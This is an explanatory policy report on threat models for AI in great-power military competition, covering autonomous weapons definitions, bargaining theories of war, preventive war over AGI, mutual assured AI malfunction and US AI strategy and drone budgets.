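# Threat Models for Military AI Competition Between Great Powers, and the Evidence for Them

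## What the scenarios are and how their plausibility is judged

A threat model describes who would act, their aims and capabilities, the steps they would take, and the harm that would result. Computer security engineers write threat models to decide which attackers a system must withstand. Military analysts now write them for artificial intelligence (AI) because the general worry that AI will make war between great powers more likely or worse is too vague to check.

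The great powers in question are the United States, China and Russia. Each has nuclear weapons that can reach the other two, and each is adding AI to its armed forces. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and China has responded by building up its own chipmakers and AI developers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). Russia has the weakest AI industry of the three but the longest recent experience of fighting with drones.

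One example is a blockade of Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The actor is the Chinese government. Its aim is to make Taiwan's leaders accept rule from Beijing without an invasion, before the United States can organise relief. The capability combines warships, coast guard cutters and missiles, which need no AI, with uncrewed boats and aircraft that patrol without a pilot for each one, and software that picks out suspicious ships from large amounts of radar and satellite data. In the first step, the coast guard announces that it will inspect every vessel bound for Taiwan. Uncrewed craft then shadow the ships that refuse, hackers disable port and power systems on the island, and the navy closes in if American escorts appear. The harm begins with blackouts, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. It spreads to the industries that rely on Taiwanese chips, and could end with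 American and Chinese ships firing at each other.

Laying the scenario out like this shows where it could fail. The uncrewed boats may be unable to tell a tanker from a frigate at night. Taiwan's engineers may restore the power in a day. Or every step may work, but AI may contribute little because China could have mounted much the same blockade with crewed ships. This last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. Both sides in a future war will certainly use AI, but it may neither cause the war nor decide it.

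Whether China would try at all depends on deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that an attack isn't worthwhile. Roughly, a government refrains when *pG* − *C* < *V*, where *G* is what it would gain from a successful attack, *p* is the chance of success, *C* is what it would lose by fighting, and *V* is the value it puts on leaving things as they are. Mines, air defences and dispersed forces lower *p*, which is called deterrence by denial. The threat of retaliation raises *C* if the attacker believes it, which is called deterrence by punishment. AI could change each term. A swarm of drones may raise *p*, or appear to, and software that finds hidden missiles may lower *C*. *V* may fall if a rival is about to gain a permanent lead. A government also needs reliable information to judge these terms, which is why the Federation of American Scientists lists reliable signalling and enough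 time to deliberate, alongside credible deterrence, among the foundations of stability between nuclear powers.

Much hostility between the great powers, such as sabotage, hacking, covert propaganda and harassment at sea, stays below the level of war. Each act is too small or too deniable for the victim to answer with armed force. China could present the start of the blockade as a customs inspection, for example. Threats of retaliation do little to deter such acts because few people believe a government would start a war over any one of them.

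### The six scenarios

The massed autonomous weapons scenario is a non-nuclear war in which one side launches thousands of cheap drones, boats or missiles that find and strike targets themselves, until the enemy runs out of interceptors. Militaries have reason to make these weapons autonomous because none has a trained operator for each of ten thousand drones, and because jamming can cut operators off from them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls such weapons increasingly critical for the United States as it prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons in 2023. The harm would be the loss of a fleet or an air force within days, and perhaps of the war.

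An attack on critical infrastructure would target the power, water, transport and communications that a rival's military and civilians depend on. It starts long before any crisis with pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a rival's networks in order to disrupt them later. AI tools can find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and adjust when the defenders respond. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this makes long campaigns against many targets cheaper. A government might use its access in the first hours of a crisis to slow the rival's mobilisation or to frighten the rival's public out of fighting. A grid failure spreads to communications and then to military readiness, and the victim may not know for some time who caused it.

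Influence operations are covert or deceptive campaigns by a state to change what people abroad believe or do. In this scenario, AI produces convincing text, audio and video in any quantity and tailors them to particular audiences. The aim might be to sway an election or to persuade voters that a distant ally is not worth defending. A single forgery is unlikely to do great damage. The Federation of American Scientists sees the danger as a slow loss of trust, but admits that such effects are diffuse and hard to measure, which makes this scenario the hardest to judge.

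Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more severe because one side's actions affect the opponent in ways that side did not intend. No one aims to cause the harm, which is unusual for a threat model. The usual scenario begins with a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. The software misidentifies an exercise as preparations to attack, or gives sound advice so quickly that officers have minutes to act on it instead of hours. Some officers rely on the software more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias). Others reject its advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion), so the rival cannot predict what they will do. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded a satellite warning of American missiles that turned out to be false. The fear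 is that officers facing a similar false alarm would have less time to respond, and that none would be inclined to doubt it.

A nuclear power has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect this capability largely by hiding their missiles in submarines and on trucks that keep moving. Analysts who expect AI to defeat this concealment imagine software that combines satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals well enough to locate all the launchers at once, so that an attacker could destroy most of them in a single strike and shoot down the few missiles that remained. Even without an attack, a government that suspected its submarines could be found might build more warheads or order its commanders to fire on the first warning, and either would make a crisis more dangerous.

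The last scenario is a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The state that is behind in AI would attack to stop a rival from building systems so capable that the rival could dictate terms. It might start by sabotaging data centres and escalate to missile strikes on them, and the rival could then retaliate. This could happen even if such systems did not exist. The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaders who believe a rival's lead would be permanent come under pressure to disrupt its AI infrastructure before it gains that lead.

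One scenario can also lead to another. Conventional strikes on command posts or sensors that also serve nuclear forces could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A cyberattack on a power grid might provoke a missile strike. Forged reports could affect how leaders interpret either event. The Federation of American Scientists describes all of these routes, and the Taiwan example illustrates them. Hackers black out an American port to delay a convoy, and a fabricated video shows the convoy firing on a ferry. China disperses its mobile missiles as a precaution, and a US decision-support system flags the dispersal as preparation for a launch. An influence operation that would be a nuisance in an ordinary year has then contributed to a far more dangerous crisis, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a scenario only because its direct harm is small.

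### Degrees of autonomy

The phrase "massed autonomous weapons" is ambiguous because most modern weapons have some autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. This includes drones with terminal guidance, software that steers them over the last stretch to a target an operator has chosen, even if the radio link is lost. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when sent against that formation and autonomous when sent to look for any tank of that model, even though only the order and perhaps a setting have changed.

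Horowitz considers four cases. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American warships since 1980, normally fires under human control, but its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could track. A missile with an AI seeker would go further, looking for its own target after launch with nobody able to call it back. An uncrewed aircraft with orders to hunt enemy bombers and fire when it identified one would go further still. An autonomous tank is the hardest case because of the variety of things it would meet on the ground. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy works best where the surroundings are "cleaner". By that rule, autonomy is more promising in a great-power war at sea and in the air than in a city, although the waters around Taiwan are full of merchant ships.

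Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn return to the subject in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They argue that autonomy is a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people use it, and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. People using the same words may mean anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a robot that decides for itself whom to kill. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds the same lack of agreement at a time when the Pentagon is pushing to put AI into weapons.

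Diplomats have fared little better. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed to characterise lethal autonomous weapons as those "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari objects in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" might cover sensors and analytical software that could do no more than supply data to such a weapon. In November, a UN conference failed to open treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no fixed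 legal status.

Which evidence is relevant depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. If the Phalanx ship-defense gun counts, navies have had autonomous weapons for more than forty years without terrible consequences. If only a machine that hunts people across open country counts, the record is very short. A writer who takes the safety record from the first definition and the alarm from the second can make the evidence appear to support any conclusion.

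The Council on Foreign Relations article divides a military operation into the decision to begin it, the choice of targets, and the use of weapons against them. Decision-support systems belong to the second stage, and American forces used one called Maven to help choose targets in the 2026 war on Iran. Because these systems are not weapons, the American directive on autonomy does not cover them. The directive also expressly excludes autonomous cyber tools. Strict rules on autonomous weapons would therefore do little about inadvertent escalation or attacks on infrastructure.

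### Tests of plausibility

National security analysts often express threat as intent multiplied by capability, and risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists uses both formulas, which rightly give zero if any factor is zero. A state that could black out a rival but has no wish to do so poses no threat for the time being. But the factors are not independent. Attackers adapt, and a defence that closes one weakness may move the attack to another, so the Federation uses the formulas as aids to thought and puts no numbers into them. The five questions below break the same factors into parts that can be assessed with evidence.

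1. Has anyone shown the capability, in combat, in a real attack or in a realistic trial?
2. Do documents or deeds show that a great power intends to use it in this way?
3. Would it work at scale against a capable opponent?
4. Could the opponent counter it, and at what price?
5. Would the effect be strategic?

Demonstrating a capability on a small scale does not show that it would work on a large one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, relays reports that about two years earlier a swarm of ten drones in eastern Ukraine identified and killed at least two soldiers without human intervention. That shows the capability, but whether ten thousand drones could find and sink a defended fleet also depends on factories, training and stocks of spare parts. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, holds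 that AI's effect on the balance of power will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology.

Intent is easiest to document when governments announce it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that on September 30 the Pentagon announced a command meant to bring together and improve its drone operations. Two months later, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is good evidence that the United States intends to have such forces, but weak evidence about when it would use them. Nobody intends inadvertent escalation, so for that scenario one has to ask whether governments intend to use machine advice in decisions where a mistake could start or widen a war.

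Countermeasures are judged mainly by their cost. Jammers, decoys, software patches and quieter submarines all blunt an attack, but a defence that costs ten times as much as the weapon it stops will not last through a long war. The final test is whether the effect is strategic, meaning that it changes who wins a war, whether a war begins or widens, or whether anyone uses nuclear weapons. A scenario that passes all five tests is plausible but may still be improbable, and estimating its probability is a task for forecasters.

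### The evidence and its common weakness

Theory can show how reasonable governments might stumble into war, but not whether any are doing so. Official documents reveal plans, though governments write many of them to impress a rival or a budget committee. Combat records show how a weapon performs when an enemy is trying hard to defeat it. Incident reports cover only the intrusions and propaganda campaigns that investigators caught, so they probably give too much weight to clumsy ones. In experiments, including wargames (structured exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict), researchers can stage a nuclear crisis repeatedly, but the players know that nobody will die. Engineers can calculate what a sensor should detect. Experts can also give their opinion, and for some scenarios there is little other evidence.

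No two great powers have fought each other with AI, so all of the evidence comes from other settings. Russia has used AI against Ukraine and the United States has used it against Iran, but neither opponent has a great power's satellites, industry or nuclear arsenal. The evidence could therefore overstate or understate the effect of AI weapons in a great-power war. A great power would jam, hack and bomb on a scale that might ruin weapons that work well today, but it would also build such weapons in numbers that no army has yet faced.

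The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists, borrowing a term from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change faster than researchers can study their effects, so governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) reported "deep uncertainty around AI impacts" as one of their most important findings and presented their ranking of the issues as one to revise when the evidence improved.

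Secrecy also distorts the record, more for some technologies than for others. Drones leave wreckage and soldiers film them, so a claim about drones without footage deserves some suspicion. But a navy that had learned to track its rival's submarines would keep that secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had succeeded or failed.

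## Theories of how AI could lead great powers to war

War costs both sides lives and money, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should do better by agreeing to that result without fighting. An account of how AI could lead to war therefore has to explain why the governments involved didn't make a deal, which many popular accounts don't try to do.

### Why rivals fail to reach a deal

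*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes the puzzle precise with an example in which two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two states *cA* and *cB* as fractions of what is at stake. A prefers peace with any share above *p* − *cA*, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *cB*. Fearon calls the space between these limits the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

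The result requires only that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's fate and that they can divide whatever they dispute, if necessary by adding side payments. When an issue seems indivisible, as Taiwan's sovereignty perhaps does, Powell (2006) argues that the real obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain.

Fearon's reasoning challenges a very common explanation of war, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave another less safe. AI seems especially likely to create this dilemma. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection of essays from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A Chinese analyst looking at a new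 American data centre cannot tell whether it will serve drug research or missile targeting, so the prudent course is to assume the worst and build one too. This can explain an arms race, but it does not by itself explain a war, because two frightened states still have a settlement available that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon identifies two reasons they might fail to reach it.

One explanation is private information. If each player in the dollar game feels sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight and no split can satisfy both. Governments could in principle correct such mistakes by showing each other their forces, but each has a reason to bluff, and revealing a plan may spoil it. In 1904 the Russian government had a low opinion of Japan's army and navy. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said their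 forces were good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. AI probably makes this problem worse. A government can parade its missiles, but nobody can judge targeting software by looking at it, and demonstrating a way into a rival's network shows the rival what to repair. One small consolation, according to Fearon's 2025 essay in the collection, is that commanders who suspect hackers have got into their systems will trust complicated operations less and may be slower to start one.

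A commitment problem can also lead to war. Both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it later, and there is no world government to enforce it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two players can divide $100 or fight over it, fighting costs each of them $20, and whoever attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $55, and no division of $100 can give both players that much. If the first attacker's chance is only 60 percent, attacking first is worth $40 and the players can still settle. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to cause a war alone, even in July 1914. But a smaller advantage still narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves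 less room for bluff and error. A cyberweapon that could blind an enemy's headquarters in the first hour, but only if the enemy had no warning, would narrow that range.

### A shift in power, worked in numbers

The commitment problem that matters most for AI arises when one state expects to grow weaker. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year. The declining state has a chance *p1* of winning a war now and a lower chance *p2* from next year on. War costs it *c*, spread over the years, and *d* is the weight it puts on the future. It does better to fight now if

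*p1* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p2* − *c*).

The left side is the average yearly value of fighting immediately. The right side is the value of the best peace the rising state can offer. The rising state can concede everything in dispute this year, which is worth 1 − *d*. But it cannot commit to being generous later, so from next year it will leave the declining state only what that state could then get by fighting, *p2* − *c*.

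If *p1* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, war now is worth 0.5 to the declining state. If the state expects its chance of winning later, *p2*, to be 0.55, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.505, and it stays at peace. If it expects *p2* to be 0.3, peace is worth only 0.28, and it attacks. It prefers war once the expected *p2* falls below about 0.544, which is a surprisingly small decline. War does little damage in this example, because a yearly loss of 0.1 is equivalent to losing one year's worth of everything in dispute.

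Fearon writes the condition as δ*p2* − *p1* > *cB*(1 − δ)², where the probabilities are the rising state's chances of winning, δ is the weight on the future and *cB* is a one-off cost. The two versions are equivalent if each probability is subtracted from 1 and *c* is set to *cB*(1 − δ). The rising state cannot take more than everything, so *p2* − *c* must count as zero whenever it is negative. With that floor, war is no longer worthwhile in the example once *c* passes 0.5, however steep the decline. A nuclear exchange would surely cost the United States or China more than half the value of anything they now dispute, so the model all but rules out open preventive war between them while each expects the other to retaliate. Preventive action could still be worthwhile to leaders who believe that their state's survival is at stake, because they will judge the cost small by comparison. It could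 also take the form of untraceable sabotage, which has a very low cost.

In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears invasion. German leaders in 1914 had something like this in mind as they watched Russia's army grow, since a stronger Russia could have coerced Austria-Hungary in the Balkans without attacking anyone. Russia might gladly have promised restraint, but no one could have enforced the promise. This preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

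All this assumes that each state acts as a single rational actor, that both know how far and when power will shift, and that a war settles the dispute permanently. The assumption of perfect knowledge fits AI badly, since no one can measure *p2* or *c* for a future war with AI. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which applies such reasons for war to rapid AI progress, adds that national pride may keep leaders from trading away any sovereignty, even where coordination requires it. The algebra shows that a rational government could choose preventive war, but not how often one would. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States with the same uncertainties and the same mistrust sometimes fight and sometimes settle, and Gartzke compares explaining any one war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

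### Six pathways

In 2025, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article considers shifts in the balance of power that tempt the stronger side, preventive wars by the weaker side, lower barriers to aggression, upheaval at home, accidents, and bad advice to leaders. According to RAND's summary, the researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the remaining risk. These judgements are based on history rather than a model, and they depend on the assumption that AI leaves the old restraints in place.

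In Fearon's framework, a shift in the balance of power should not by itself cause war, because the state that has gained strength demands more and the weaker one concedes it. War can follow when the stronger state overrates its new weapons. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often expect new technology to bring a quick victory. Germany trusted its railways and its war plan in 1914, the United States expected precision weapons to make war in Iraq easy in 2003, and Russia expected to take Ukraine quickly in 2022. AI could support the same illusion by seeming to offer a way to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders in the first hours. These examples are persuasive about how wars start, but they leave out the many occasions when a government acquired an impressive new weapon and did not attack anyone.

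RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, examines whether autonomous weapons might reduce what leaders stand to lose by choosing war. A leader who can send machines has fewer deaths to justify. The bargaining range, meaning the settlements both sides would prefer to war, is as wide as the combined losses they expect from fighting. Smaller expected losses therefore narrow the range but cannot close it while any remain. The danger arises when the two sides also have private information.

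In the dispute over $100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight. A doesn't know B's cost of war, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. If war would cost A $20, A's best demand under Fearon's solution to this game is $60. B then fights if its own cost is below $10, a 25 percent chance. If an army of robots cuts A's cost to $10, A's best demand rises to $65 and the chance of war to 37.5 percent. The fear that robots could make war more likely therefore has a sound basis, but the danger lies in one side having them before the other does. If B also acquires robots and its possible costs halve too, A's best demand drops to $55 and the chance of war returns to 25 percent.

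Robots could make leaders more willing to go to war by sparing soldiers, but the prospect of losing cities restrains Washington and Beijing most, and an uncrewed fleet does nothing to protect cities. The argument is much stronger for a great power's war against a small country, or for a skirmish over an uninhabited reef.

Mass unemployment or unrest caused by AI might lead a government to look for a foreign enemy. But Fearon's 2025 essay argues that AI-driven propaganda would deepen division and distrust, making it harder for a society to act together. A government in that position would have trouble raising an army. This pathway is the hardest to assess with a bargaining model, because Fearon deliberately leaves domestic politics out of his.

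Accidents, such as a drone firing without orders, are easy to confuse with bad advice from AI. Mueller, who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, calls the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident, since leaders on both sides still have to decide to go on fighting. Bad advice is more troubling because it can affect that decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The source may be exaggerating, and the account does not establish what China would have done. Still, it is a real case of one great power preparing to act against another's ship because of a machine's mistake. No weapon malfunctioned,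 and the officers would have been acting deliberately on a false belief.

Bad advice and preventive war seem the most serious of the six. Bad advice damages the judgement that all the other restraints depend on, and preventive war can happen without anyone making a mistake.

### Preventive war over AI

Most writing on preventive war over AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war only if a decisive lead is possible, rivals see it coming, and an attack could stop it.

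**Is a decisive lead possible?** Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: weapons that no one can defend against, protection from even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the power to manipulate a rival's politics. Fearon argues in a 2025 essay that none of these is likely to undo the vulnerability created by nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States, which has thousands more of them. Before 1945, the stronger side in a contest between great powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Nuclear powers compete by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the stronger one. AGI would not change this unless it could destroy or block nearly all of a rival's retaliation.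 Whether it could is a separate technical question, and no government could rehearse such an operation.

Fearon adds that putting even a brilliant weapon design into use requires thousands of small decisions that people disagree about. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that enemies adapt in war, so even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories and the advantage of being first is smaller than it seems.

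This is a good case against the idea that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but it is less complete as a case against preventive war. In Fearon's own earlier work, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept. That peace can become much worse even if no one can conquer the state. Fearon allows that AI-improved targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that the first state to exploit such improvements may be able to seize marginal territory. If the American government expected to lose its position in the western Pacific that way, it would have a motive to act sooner. Fearon would answer that a state can resist coercion over vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Whether that answer applies here depends largely on whether Taiwan is vital to the United States, which is a political question.

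The numerical example assumes that both governments know *p2*, but Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. He argues that leaders' beliefs about that progress will matter more than the truth. A government might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. Kreps worries about a long period before AGI arrives in which states know little about each other's abilities, and she concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because firms and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors under pressure have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. A fast, secret race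 would leave states uncertain about each other's abilities and also encourage firms and governments to cut corners.

A state that clearly sees a rival's lead might still not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. Sabotage would defeat the purpose of that strategy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a system built by a private company. The leading state can also have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

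A state trying to stop a rival's AI programme could target data centres, chip factories, power plants, the AI models themselves or the people who build them, using anything from hacking and assassination to missile strikes. It can choose whichever target the defender has neglected to protect, and some attacks are so cheap that even a small chance of success might justify them. But Mueller notes that crippling an AI industry as extensive as America's would take more than a few strikes with low casualties. Sabotage small enough to deny may cause only a short delay, which is useful only if the attacker can catch up in that time. An attack large enough to end the programme would be obvious and would invite retaliation, possibly nuclear.

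### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. They argue that the great powers are already close to what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. Expecting this would deter every state from making the bid. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

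Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack responds to an event nobody could mistake, whereas one that practises MAIM must act on a guess about what a rival's computers will produce in some months' time, when that rival has attacked no one. The government must also believe all the premises of the preventive-war argument, including the doubtful one that sabotage works. If sabotage fails, the government may start a war without stopping the AI.

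RAND's Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr replied within days of the proposal, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mueller draws on that reply in the 2025 collection to explain why threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter an attack on a state's AI sector. A state that is losing the race would gladly trade its own AI industry for the destruction of its rival's more valuable one. The threatened punishment must therefore go beyond the attacker's AI sector, but the further it goes, the less believable it becomes. Declaring in advance exactly which acts will bring retaliation makes the threat more believable, but it also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Such threats would also do little to deter deniable sabotage.

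Other critics would stop relying on threats as the main source of stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that great-power relations may become more volatile but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the players also face shared and growing risks, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems. The bargaining model also provides a basis for reassurance. Fearon observes that a rising state may have an incentive to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength because this can prevent an attack on it, as the great powers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes did with territory. For AI, Mueller's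 suggestions include exchanges of technology between American and Chinese firms and even leaving American data centres deliberately open to attack, though it would be hard to win support for either in Washington.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare counters to whatever weapons a rival's AI produces, so that it can survive the transition to AGI whoever leads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), instead needs data centres to stay vulnerable, and they favour remote sites where a strike would kill few people. A resilient industry would be spread out, duplicated and hard to disable. If both great powers built that way, they would be less tempted to sabotage each other, but neither could count on sabotage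 to stop the other.

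## What the official documents of the United States, China and Russia show

Preventive war depends on what leaders believe about a rival's progress, and outsiders have to infer those beliefs largely from what governments publish. Strategies and military textbooks are evidence of what a government intends to do. Budgets and contracts are evidence of the effort it is making, because money spent on one weapon cannot buy another, but none of these documents proves that a weapon works.

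An American programme also passes through several stages that news reports often treat as one. The Pentagon asks for money, Congress grants some of it, companies deliver what they can, and units learn to use the result or leave it unused. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that many American projects would never reach fruition and that the forces would rarely use some of the others.

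Official statements also serve to win budgets and deter rivals. Contract clauses and orders with deadlines therefore deserve more trust than speeches, because the people who issue them have to bear the consequences.

### American strategy and spending

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out American aims on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wants an "AI-first" force and calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future. He writes that leaders must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

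The strategy creates seven "pace-setting projects", each with one responsible leader and a first demonstration due within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about foreign technology into American weapons within hours. The other four projects cover simulation, deterrence and office work, including access to commercial AI models for the department's three million staff.

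Hegseth's orders require suppliers to be able to get their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in law. Exercises without meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding, and new contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". These orders are strong evidence for one part of the inadvertent escalation scenario, since the United States plainly intends to use machine advice in planning and fighting wars. No strategy could show whether the agents give good advice, and 30 days is a short time to find out how a new model behaves when it plans a campaign.

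In 2023 the Biden administration announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable drones within two years to counter China. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Defense One, 2026).

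That group received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, within a total defence request of $1.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Part of the increase comes from a change in accounting, because the request combines all spending on uncrewed systems for the first time, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site. The official put the combined sum at $53.6 billion.

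Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a breakdown of the smaller figure:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against them | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Only about 8 percent of the total is labeled as autonomy, though some of the systems in the first row will presumably be autonomous too. More than a quarter is for defense against drones. Citing the full sum as spending on autonomous weapons therefore greatly overstates that spending.

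The quantities are also uncertain. On October 14, Hegseth told an Army conference that the department would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. The firmest figure in Oliverio's account is a $1 billion Army plan from December 2025 for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. The Army expected only tens of thousands of them in 2026. Orders from the other services might account for some of the difference, but a speech is weaker evidence of quantities than a delivery schedule would be.

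Hegseth also asked for about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Oliverio says this sum is separate from the 2027 budget request, and that nothing in the request shows that all of it would go on drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers much less through the ordinary budget, with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues for annual funding on the grounds that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve lasting progress.

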